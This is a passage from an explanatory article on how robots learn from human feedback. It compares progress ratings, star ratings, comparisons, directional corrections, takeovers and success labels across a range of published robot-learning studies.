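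For the third study, the group recruited 40 passers-by in a university building. Each steered a robot arm to pour a topping on ice cream, then watched a replay and gave both ratings at ten points. The final progress rating was below 90 in all six failed attempts and averaged 98.8 in the successful ones. One person sent the arm back to the start to get a better grip, and their progress ratings fell at that point and then rose again.

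This could help with the praise loops that trap a robot under reward shaping. Suppose the teacher puts progress at 80 on one tile and 90 on the next. If the program rewards the change in progress, the robot earns 10 for rolling forward and loses 10 for rolling back, so it gains nothing by going back and forth (ignoring discounting). If the program rewarded the progress score itself, the robot could collect 90 points per step by waiting just outside the dock.

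The 2024 studies didn't train a robot on people's progress ratings, so they don't show how much those ratings would help it learn. Researchers have since had models estimate progress from camera images, and *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys this fast-growing work. *Event2Reward* (2026), for example, uses a model's progress estimates for reward shaping. Such a model could do part of an evaluator's job, but a progress score from a person or a model still doesn't specify which action the robot should take next.

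### Stars or comparisons

If people's standards shift, they may find it easier to say which of two attempts was better. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, tested this with 30 people and Pepper, a humanoid robot that had to swing a ball on a string and catch it in a cup. One group gave each attempt one to five stars, and the other watched two attempts and chose the better one. Teaching ended after five catches in a row or 80 attempts.

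| | Stars | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts until the first catch | 36 | 18.9 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 18% | 30% |
| Teaching time | 6.5 minutes | 7.2 minutes |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, but the difference in teaching time isn't. Workload and satisfaction were also similar. Comparisons did better even though they provide at most half a bit of information per attempt, compared with 2.3 bits for a star rating.

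Interviews suggest why. Early in the lesson, many people in the star group gave five stars when the ball came near the cup, but later they gave five stars only for catches. Nobody in the comparison group reported changing strategy.

The two groups' robots used different learning methods, so the researchers repeated the test with cameras instead of people. The star group's method then did better, succeeding in 25% of attempts, compared with 19% for the comparison method. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that comparisons had won earlier because people gave the feedback. That is likely, but the cameras gave the star group's method the exact distance between ball and cup rather than a score from one to five. Some of the star group's earlier loss could therefore come from the coarse scale. Rounding the cameras' measurements to five levels would have separated the two causes.

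A program can also make the comparisons, using ratings people have already given. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings from 50 people who had rated a learner continuously by moving a mouse pointer, with the interface from *GUIDE* (2024). The program compares only ratings from the same five seconds, because the person's standard has little time to change in that period. Ten ratings give 45 pairs, and the program treats nearly equal ratings as ties. When the feedback was good, learners trained on these pairs did better than learners trained on the raw ratings. With poor feedback, the program also had to combine the judgments of several people to get this improvement.

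White and colleagues found that people considered comparisons more demanding and frustrating than ratings. The teacher also has to watch two attempts for each comparison.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested ten-point ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations on ten simulated tasks, and the best format depended on the task. But each learner received 10,000 pieces of feedback, far more than a person could give in one lesson. With that many examples, it matters less whether a format identifies the right action.

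The cup-and-ball group later kept its comparisons as they were and added other kinds of feedback. In *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* (Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer, 2025), people could also mark movements to imitate or avoid, and demonstrate a movement by hand. The robot learned better with these additions.

### Training people to give better rewards

Another option is to keep the rating scale and train the teacher. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), 20 people taught a robot arm to reach a point. The screen showed the arm's position and a proposed movement, and the person set a reward with a slider. The robot learned from eight such rewards, the minimum its program needed.

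Ten people then practised with a second slider that showed the ideal reward, and the other ten did the same exercises without seeing it. The exercises changed one thing at a time, first the direction of the movement, then the distance from the target, then the size of the movement.

For the guided group, the error in people's rewards fell by 83% and the error in the robot's path by 89%. The unguided group didn't clearly improve. On a second skill, reaching a line, the guided group's reward error fell by 64% without any practice on that skill. The robot's path error fell by 70%, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the paper's claim that training also improves what the robot learns on new skills is too strong.

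People needed the guidance partly because the ideal rewards were so counterintuitive. For the first skill, the formula was

reward = −0.01 × (distance² + movement²)

with both lengths in millimetres. If the arm is 30 mm from the target, moving straight to it earns −18, moving 30 mm the wrong way also earns −18, and staying still earns −9. The robot reaches the target only because its program adds up future rewards, and every step spent away from the target costs more. A teacher who rewards the arm for heading the right way is therefore "wrong" by this formula. The training taught people to suit one particular program, and a designer might do better to choose a program that suits the way people already judge.

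The researchers also trained ten more people to supply the right movements directly, which the robot then learned to imitate. On the first skill, imitation gave a more accurate path for runs of up to about 2.8 seconds, and teaching with rewards did better on longer runs. On the second skill, rewards did better after 0.7 seconds. One likely reason is that small errors in imitated movements add up, while a program that plans for future rewards keeps steering the arm back. But the two groups' robots used different learning methods, so this advantage may come from the planning and not from the rewards people gave.

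## Robots with too many actions to list

Most of the learners so far chose from a short list of actions. A robot arm's action is a set of numbers, one per joint, and each number can take any value in the joint's range. Even if the designer allows only three settings per joint (turn one way, turn the other way, or stay still), an arm with seven joints has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions. With ten settings per joint, it has ten million.

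Nobody could search a menu of 2,187 actions while a robot waits. Two buttons are still enough for evaluation, but each press gives the robot almost no information. If only one action is right, the first "good" or "bad" provides an average of 0.006 bit, compared with 11.1 bits for naming the action. A robot that learns by elimination makes an average of 1,093 wrong moves in a single state before finding the right one. With real arms, more than one action is often good enough, because slightly different settings can have the same effect. If 100 of the 2,187 actions are good enough, the average falls to about 21 wrong moves.

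### What a designer can offer instead

A designer who can't show the full action set has four main options:

- The teacher presses only "good" and "bad".
- The teacher picks from a short menu of high-level actions, such as "pick up the cup", and a separate program works out the joint movements.
- The teacher pushes the robot's action in a direction, such as further left.
- The teacher takes over the controls and moves the robot.

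The kitchen and cocktail experiments both used a short menu, which keeps most of the advantages of instruction. But people can teach the robot only what is on the menu. Some people who taught the cocktail robot wanted to correct the way it gripped an object, but their menu had no option for that. Adding every possible grip would again make the actions too numerous to list.

A robot can also pause and offer its user a few alternative movements. Bıyık describes such a method in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* and notes that it works mainly when the user can easily understand how the robot presents the alternatives. Pausing before every action, as SPARC did, is impractical for a robot that sends its joints 50 commands a second. With a two-second wait before each command, one minute of movement would take more than an hour and a half.

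### Evaluation alone

Sheidlower, Short and Moore (2022), in *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, built a learner for continuous actions whose teacher needs only "good" and "bad". They call it CAIR, for Continuous Action-space Interactive Reinforcement learning. It trains two neural networks side by side. One learns from the teacher's presses, which count as +1 or −1, and the other learns from the task's own reward. Each network proposes an average action, and CAIR blends the two:

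blended action = w × teacher network's action + (1 − w) × task network's action

w = tanh(D) or κ, whichever is smaller

D measures how far apart the two proposals are. For a single joint, it is the squared difference between them divided by 2σ², where σ is the spread of the task network's possible actions. Tanh squeezes D into the range from 0 to 1, and κ is the designer's limit on how much to trust the teacher. The robot then picks a random action near the blended one.

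For example, let κ be 0.6 and σ be 5°. The task network proposes leaving a joint where it is.

- If the teacher network proposes turning it by 10°, D is 100/50 = 2 and tanh(D) is 0.96. The limit applies, so the robot aims for 6°.
- If the teacher network proposes 1°, D is 0.02 and the robot practically ignores it.
- If σ has shrunk to 1°, the same 1° proposal gives D = 0.5, and the robot aims for 0.46°.

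In the last case, oddly, the teacher's opinion gains weight as the task network's confidence increases, whereas in Advise confident experience can outweigh the teacher's labels. Only κ prevents the teacher from having complete control.

The researchers tested CAIR with simulated teachers that followed rules a person could also use. In one task, a robot had to push a ball to one of four corners, and the teacher pressed "good" whenever the robot was pushing the ball and "bad" otherwise. CAIR succeeded half the time after about 25 minutes, far ahead of learners without a teacher. It also overtook a version of TAMER that chose from a fixed list of actions, even when TAMER's teacher judged every action correctly. Sheidlower and colleagues attribute this to CAIR's greater precision, because a fixed list leaves out the movements between its entries.

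In the other task, a two-legged figure learned to walk. CAIR improved quickly at first, but some learners without a teacher later outperformed it. The researchers suspect that the teacher became uninformative because it pressed "good" almost all the time once the figure was walking. A teacher that presses "good" 99% of the time provides only 0.08 bit of information per press.

CAIR's results come from the best of several simulated teachers, and the researchers say the method still needs tests with people and on a real robot. For human teachers, they planned a switch that repeats the same feedback until the teacher changes it, which would save a lot of button presses.

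### When a teacher can send only a binary signal

People who can't use a joystick or keyboard because of a disability may have no practical way to teach a robot except by judging its actions. When a person sees an error, their brain produces a distinctive electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used this response in place of the "bad" button.

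Seven people watched a simulated wheeled robot find its way round obstacles. The robot acted once every 1.5 seconds so that the program could match each brain response to a single action. In the first 20 minutes, the program learned to recognise each person's error response from about 600 actions that a route planner had already marked as right or wrong. Each person then watched the robot learn for 25 minutes, which gave the robot about 1,000 labels. The robot then practised alone with the task's own reward, using what it had learned from the person to guide its early attempts.

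This worked for the five people whose error responses the program classified with 60% to 67% accuracy. It failed for the other two, for whom accuracy was 56% and 57%. Raising accuracy from 56% to 60% nearly triples the maximum information the labels can carry, from 10 bits per 1,000 labels to 29.

Akinola and colleagues gave their robot three actions: moving forward 30 cm, turning 30° left and turning 30° right. They kept the list short so that people could tell the actions apart and judge them, and left continuous actions to future work. In theory, a person could also use a binary signal to choose from a menu, because 12 correct yes/no answers are enough to pick one of 2,187 actions. If only 60% of the answers were correct, it would take at least 380.

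### Pushing an action in a direction

A better option for a teacher who can press buttons is to have two per joint, one for each direction, which makes 14 for a seven-joint arm. Each extra joint adds only two buttons but would multiply the length of a full menu.

Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, used this kind of correction for two tasks in which the action is a single direction: aiming a shot in simulated billiards and steering a four-legged robot round obstacles. The teacher looks at an action and says whether it is fine, should turn clockwise or should turn anticlockwise. A neural network φ learns to predict this correction for any action a in any state s. The robot then corrects its own actions, without asking the teacher again, by repeating

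a ← a + φ(s, a)

until the action stops changing. In billiards, each correction in the training data counted as 5°. A shot that is 12° off would therefore be about 7° off after one repetition and 2° off after two.

With simulated teachers, it took about five times as many good/bad labels as corrections to speed up learning by the same amount in billiards, and almost ten times as many in the obstacle task. Information per label explains the billiards result well. The good/bad teacher accepted any shot within 5° of the right direction, which is 1/36 of all directions, so a label for a random shot carries 0.18 bit. If the same tolerance applies to corrections, each carries 1.16 bits, about six times as much. In the obstacle task the tolerance was 20°, and the same calculation gives a ratio of less than three. The larger advantage of corrections there must have another cause, perhaps that the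 program can follow them step by step to the right action instead of having to find it by chance.

The researchers then gave 500 corrections themselves in less than 40 minutes. The resulting policy guided a real robot through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. At the same pace, giving the 3,000 to 4,000 good/bad labels used in the simulation would have taken four or five hours.

These corrections work much better for small adjustments than for large ones. After the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15°, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 corrections raised it to 82%. In a building with doorways and narrow corridors, the original policy succeeded 68% of the time. Corrections that could turn the robot all the way around lowered this to 61% and raised the collision rate from 4% to 21%. A planner that knew the map and could turn just as freely reached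 93%, so better routes existed, but the network had not learned them.

### Treating a correction as a set of acceptable actions

In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026) present CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), a method that treats each correction a teacher gives a robot as defining a set of acceptable actions. The usual approach treats the corrected action as the exact answer, which causes trouble if the teacher's hand shakes or the teacher only meant "a bit faster".

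Suppose the best speed for a robot's hand is 18 cm per second. The robot moves at 10, and the teacher takes over and moves it at 20. CLIC draws a circle around the teacher's action (in one dimension, an interval) that contains every action a for which

distance(a, teacher's action) ≤ (1 − ε) × distance(robot's action, teacher's action)

With ε = 0.5, the acceptable speeds are 15 to 25. Later corrections narrow the range:

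| Robot's speed | Teacher's speed | Acceptable speeds | Overlap so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |
| 24 | 17 | 13.5 to 20.5 | 15 to 20.5 |
| 15.5 | 19 | 17.25 to 20.75 | 17.25 to 20.5 |

None of the teacher's three speeds was right, but the overlap still contains 18. A simple imitation program would average the three speeds. Many robots use more flexible models, which can learn to reproduce each speed, including its error.

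CLIC uses a different set of acceptable actions when the teacher gives a direction. If the robot moves at 10 and the teacher asks for "faster", the program might record a small step to 11. If it treated 11 as the exact answer, this old correction would pull the robot back once it had reached 17. CLIC instead accepts every action that is closer to 11 than to 10, so 17 remains acceptable. For a robot with several joints, it narrows this set to a cone that points in the direction the teacher gave.

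CLIC doesn't store the overlaps. It draws sample actions from the current policy and gives each a weight:

weight = current probability × 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − d)/T))

For a circle, r is the radius, d is the action's distance from the teacher's action, and T sets how soft the circle's edge is. The program scales the weights to add up to 100% and trains the policy to match them by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. In the example, suppose the policy chooses between speeds of 12, 18 and 24 with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. After the first correction, with r = 5 and T = 1, the targets are 7%, 74% and 19%. The policy shifts towards 18, which it already preferred to 24, rather than towards the teacher's exact speed of 20.

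Li and colleagues prove that, in a fixed state with a single region of best actions, the overlap shrinks until only best actions remain. The proof assumes that the robot keeps trying actions from the overlap, that the teacher has some chance of correcting any bad one, and that every set contains at least one best action. A robot with continuous states rarely encounters the same state twice, so in practice CLIC relies on the network to generalize corrections to similar states.

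In simulation, a scripted teacher gave corrections for several tasks. The table shows success rates for two of them, Square and Pick-Can, in that order. Diffusion Policy is a widely used imitation method that treats each correction as exact.

| Teacher's input | CLIC with cones | CLIC with circles | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact actions | 93% / 98% | 96% / 99% | 95% / 98% |
| Actions with random errors | 93% / 97% | 86% / 100% | 0% / 47% |
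| Directions only | 94% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Using sets barely hurts performance when the teacher is exact, and it helps a great deal when the teacher isn't. A variant of Diffusion Policy for corrupted data did better with random errors, at 48% and 95%. Circles fail when the teacher's corrections are directions, because a small circle around 11 excludes the best speed of 18, so the designer has to know which kind of correction the teacher is giving. Another learner used only the fact that the teacher's action was better than the robot's, and it never succeeded at either task, because a comparison alone leaves too many possible actions open.

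The researchers also taught a real seven-joint arm. In one task, the arm had to push one object into another. On the hardest version, CLIC succeeded in 80% of tests and Diffusion Policy in 30%, though the tests used only ten starting positions. When the arm learned to pour marbles from a bottle, the teacher took over during about the first 15 attempts, then switched to giving directions for fine adjustments.

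CLIC learns only from the steps that the teacher corrects. If the robot starts out fairly good, it makes few mistakes, so CLIC has little to learn from. Li and colleagues suggest adding evaluation so that the teacher can also reinforce what the robot does well.

### Taking over the controls

In *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2022), Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues had already combined corrections with evaluation. Twelve people used a gamepad to teach a simulated arm four tasks, such as closing a microwave and unplugging a charger. Each action was seven numbers, six for the hand's movement and one for the gripper, and the arm took 20 actions a second.

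Their method, CEILing, starts every attempt with the verdict "good", which stays in force until the teacher presses a button to change it. The teacher can also steer the arm at any time. The program then trains the policy with

loss = −q × log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action and q is its weight. An action that the teacher leaves alone has a weight of 1, and a rejected one has a weight of 0, so the program ignores it without learning to avoid it. A corrected action has a weight equal to the number of uncorrected actions divided by the number of corrected ones. If the teacher corrects 15% of actions, each correction counts 5.7 times as much as an ordinary action.

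All the robots began with the same ten demonstrations. The averages below give each task equal weight.

| What the robot learned from | Average success | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten demonstrations only | 38% | 20–78% |
| Evaluation | 49% | 32–81% |
| Corrections | 73% | 66–80% |
| Corrections, with silence as approval | 85% | 80–92% |
| Corrections, silence as approval and a reject button (CEILing) | 92% | 90–94% |

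Corrections made the largest difference. Evaluation did poorly partly because the program could store only actions the robot had already taken, so the teacher could never show it a better one. Bad actions also got into the data when teachers pressed the button slightly late. Treating silence as approval added 12 percentage points to corrections, and the reject button added another 7. The 7-point gain is the least certain because results varied by about as much between teachers.

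Even so, every participant said the reject button helped when they couldn't correct the robot effectively, for example when the arm had twisted into an awkward position or knocked an object off the table. Less skilled teachers benefited most and used the button more often. Across all teachers, the button was used on an average of only 1% to 7% of steps, depending on the task.

Silence may deserve a subtler reading than plain approval. Bıyık describes a method called MILE, which assumes that people take over when they expect to do enough better than the robot to justify the effort. In simplified form, the chance of a takeover is

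P(takeover) = Φ(gain − c)

where the gain is how much better the teacher expects to do, c is the cost of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If c is 1, the chance is 84% for a gain of 2 and 16% for no gain at all. A teacher with nothing to gain is therefore about five times as likely to stay silent as one with a gain of 2.

The effort of steering a robot depends on the controls. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people demonstrate tasks by moving the robot's arm by hand, with a joystick or with gestures. Wrapping a cable round a fixture took 24 seconds by hand and more than a minute with either the joystick or gestures. People rated the mental demand at 1.7 out of 7 by hand and 3.9 with the joystick. When the robot replayed the recordings, it wrapped the cable properly only 49% to 58% of the time. A takeover can therefore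 give the robot a poor example to copy, and the teacher also has to react to a robot that is already moving.

### Recognising success without knowing how to produce it

Evaluation has one clear advantage here, because people can recognise a success that they couldn't produce or describe. For example, anyone can see whether a robot caught a ball, even though nobody can list the joint angles needed to catch it. Li and colleagues taught their arm to catch a ball on a string using only directions, because the task was too fast for a person to demonstrate with their equipment. The arm eventually caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time, and always within two attempts.

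This advantage is much weaker when a bad result doesn't reveal which action caused it. *π\*0.6* (2025), an article by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes how its espresso-making robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle. Later the robot struggles to fit the portafilter into the machine. A teacher who presses "bad" at that point blames the insertion rather than the grasp that caused the problem. As with the cleaning robot's route round the sofa, only a teacher who already knows the right action can judge the grasp when it happens.

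The teacher can avoid this problem by judging only the whole attempt, but then the program has to find the mistake. In the accompanying paper, *π\*0.6* (2025), the robot had up to 200 seconds to make a double espresso. At 50 commands a second, one attempt can contain 10,000 commands, and the verdict provides at most one bit of information about all of them.

### Success labels and takeovers in one robot

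Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π\*0.6*, a revised version of that paper, explain how the robot finds its mistakes. It runs on a large neural network that turns camera images and a written request into movements. After the network has learned the basics from demonstrations, the robot practises:

1. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert takes over during some attempts.
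2. The program gives a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one.
3. A second network learns to predict the reward still to come. In a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps remaining.
4. The program compares predictions before and after each short stretch of movement to work out its advantage, the quantity that COACH assumes a teacher's presses express.
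5. The main network trains on all the data, with a label that marks each stretch as better or worse than a threshold. When the robot works, the program always requests the better kind.

Suppose that just before the robot grasps the portafilter, the second network predicts that 3,000 steps remain. The grasp takes 50 steps, and the network then predicts that 5,000 remain, because portafilters at that angle have caused trouble in earlier attempts. The advantage is −50 − 5,000 + 3,000 = −2,050, so the program marks the grasp as bad before anything has visibly gone wrong, and the person who judged the attempts never had to identify it.

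For espresso and for folding varied laundry, adding this practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. The experiments say more about the success labels than about the takeovers:

- In T-shirt folding, the robot practised without takeovers for two rounds of 300 attempts each. Successes per hour rose by 50%, and the success rate passed 90% after the first round.
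- In a stricter test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar in the wrong place. Two rounds of 600 attempts, again without takeovers, brought its success rate to 97%.
- In box assembly, each round combined 600 unaided attempts with 360 that included takeovers. The robot eventually folded and labelled boxes about 90% of the time, but this doesn't show how much the takeovers contributed.
- In folding T-shirts and shorts, a robot that learned only from demonstrations and takeovers did worse than one that also learned from its own attempts.

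Amin and colleagues report that whether takeovers or unaided practice helped more depended on the task, and that using both generally worked best. They found takeovers useful for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. But the program labels every takeover as good, even though experts don't always act perfectly. The 2025 version of the paper adds that takeovers can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. Success labels can improve speed because the program subtracts a point for every step.

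How the program used the data also mattered. When the researchers gave the same data to two other learning methods, neither did much better than a robot that had learned only from demonstrations.

Success labels are easy to give, but the robot needs hundreds of attempts to learn from them. Someone also has to reset the task after each attempt, and a round of training took an average of 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor. In Chisari and colleagues' study, participants spent about 20 minutes per task, mostly on much simpler movements, and their corrections showed the robot directly what to do.
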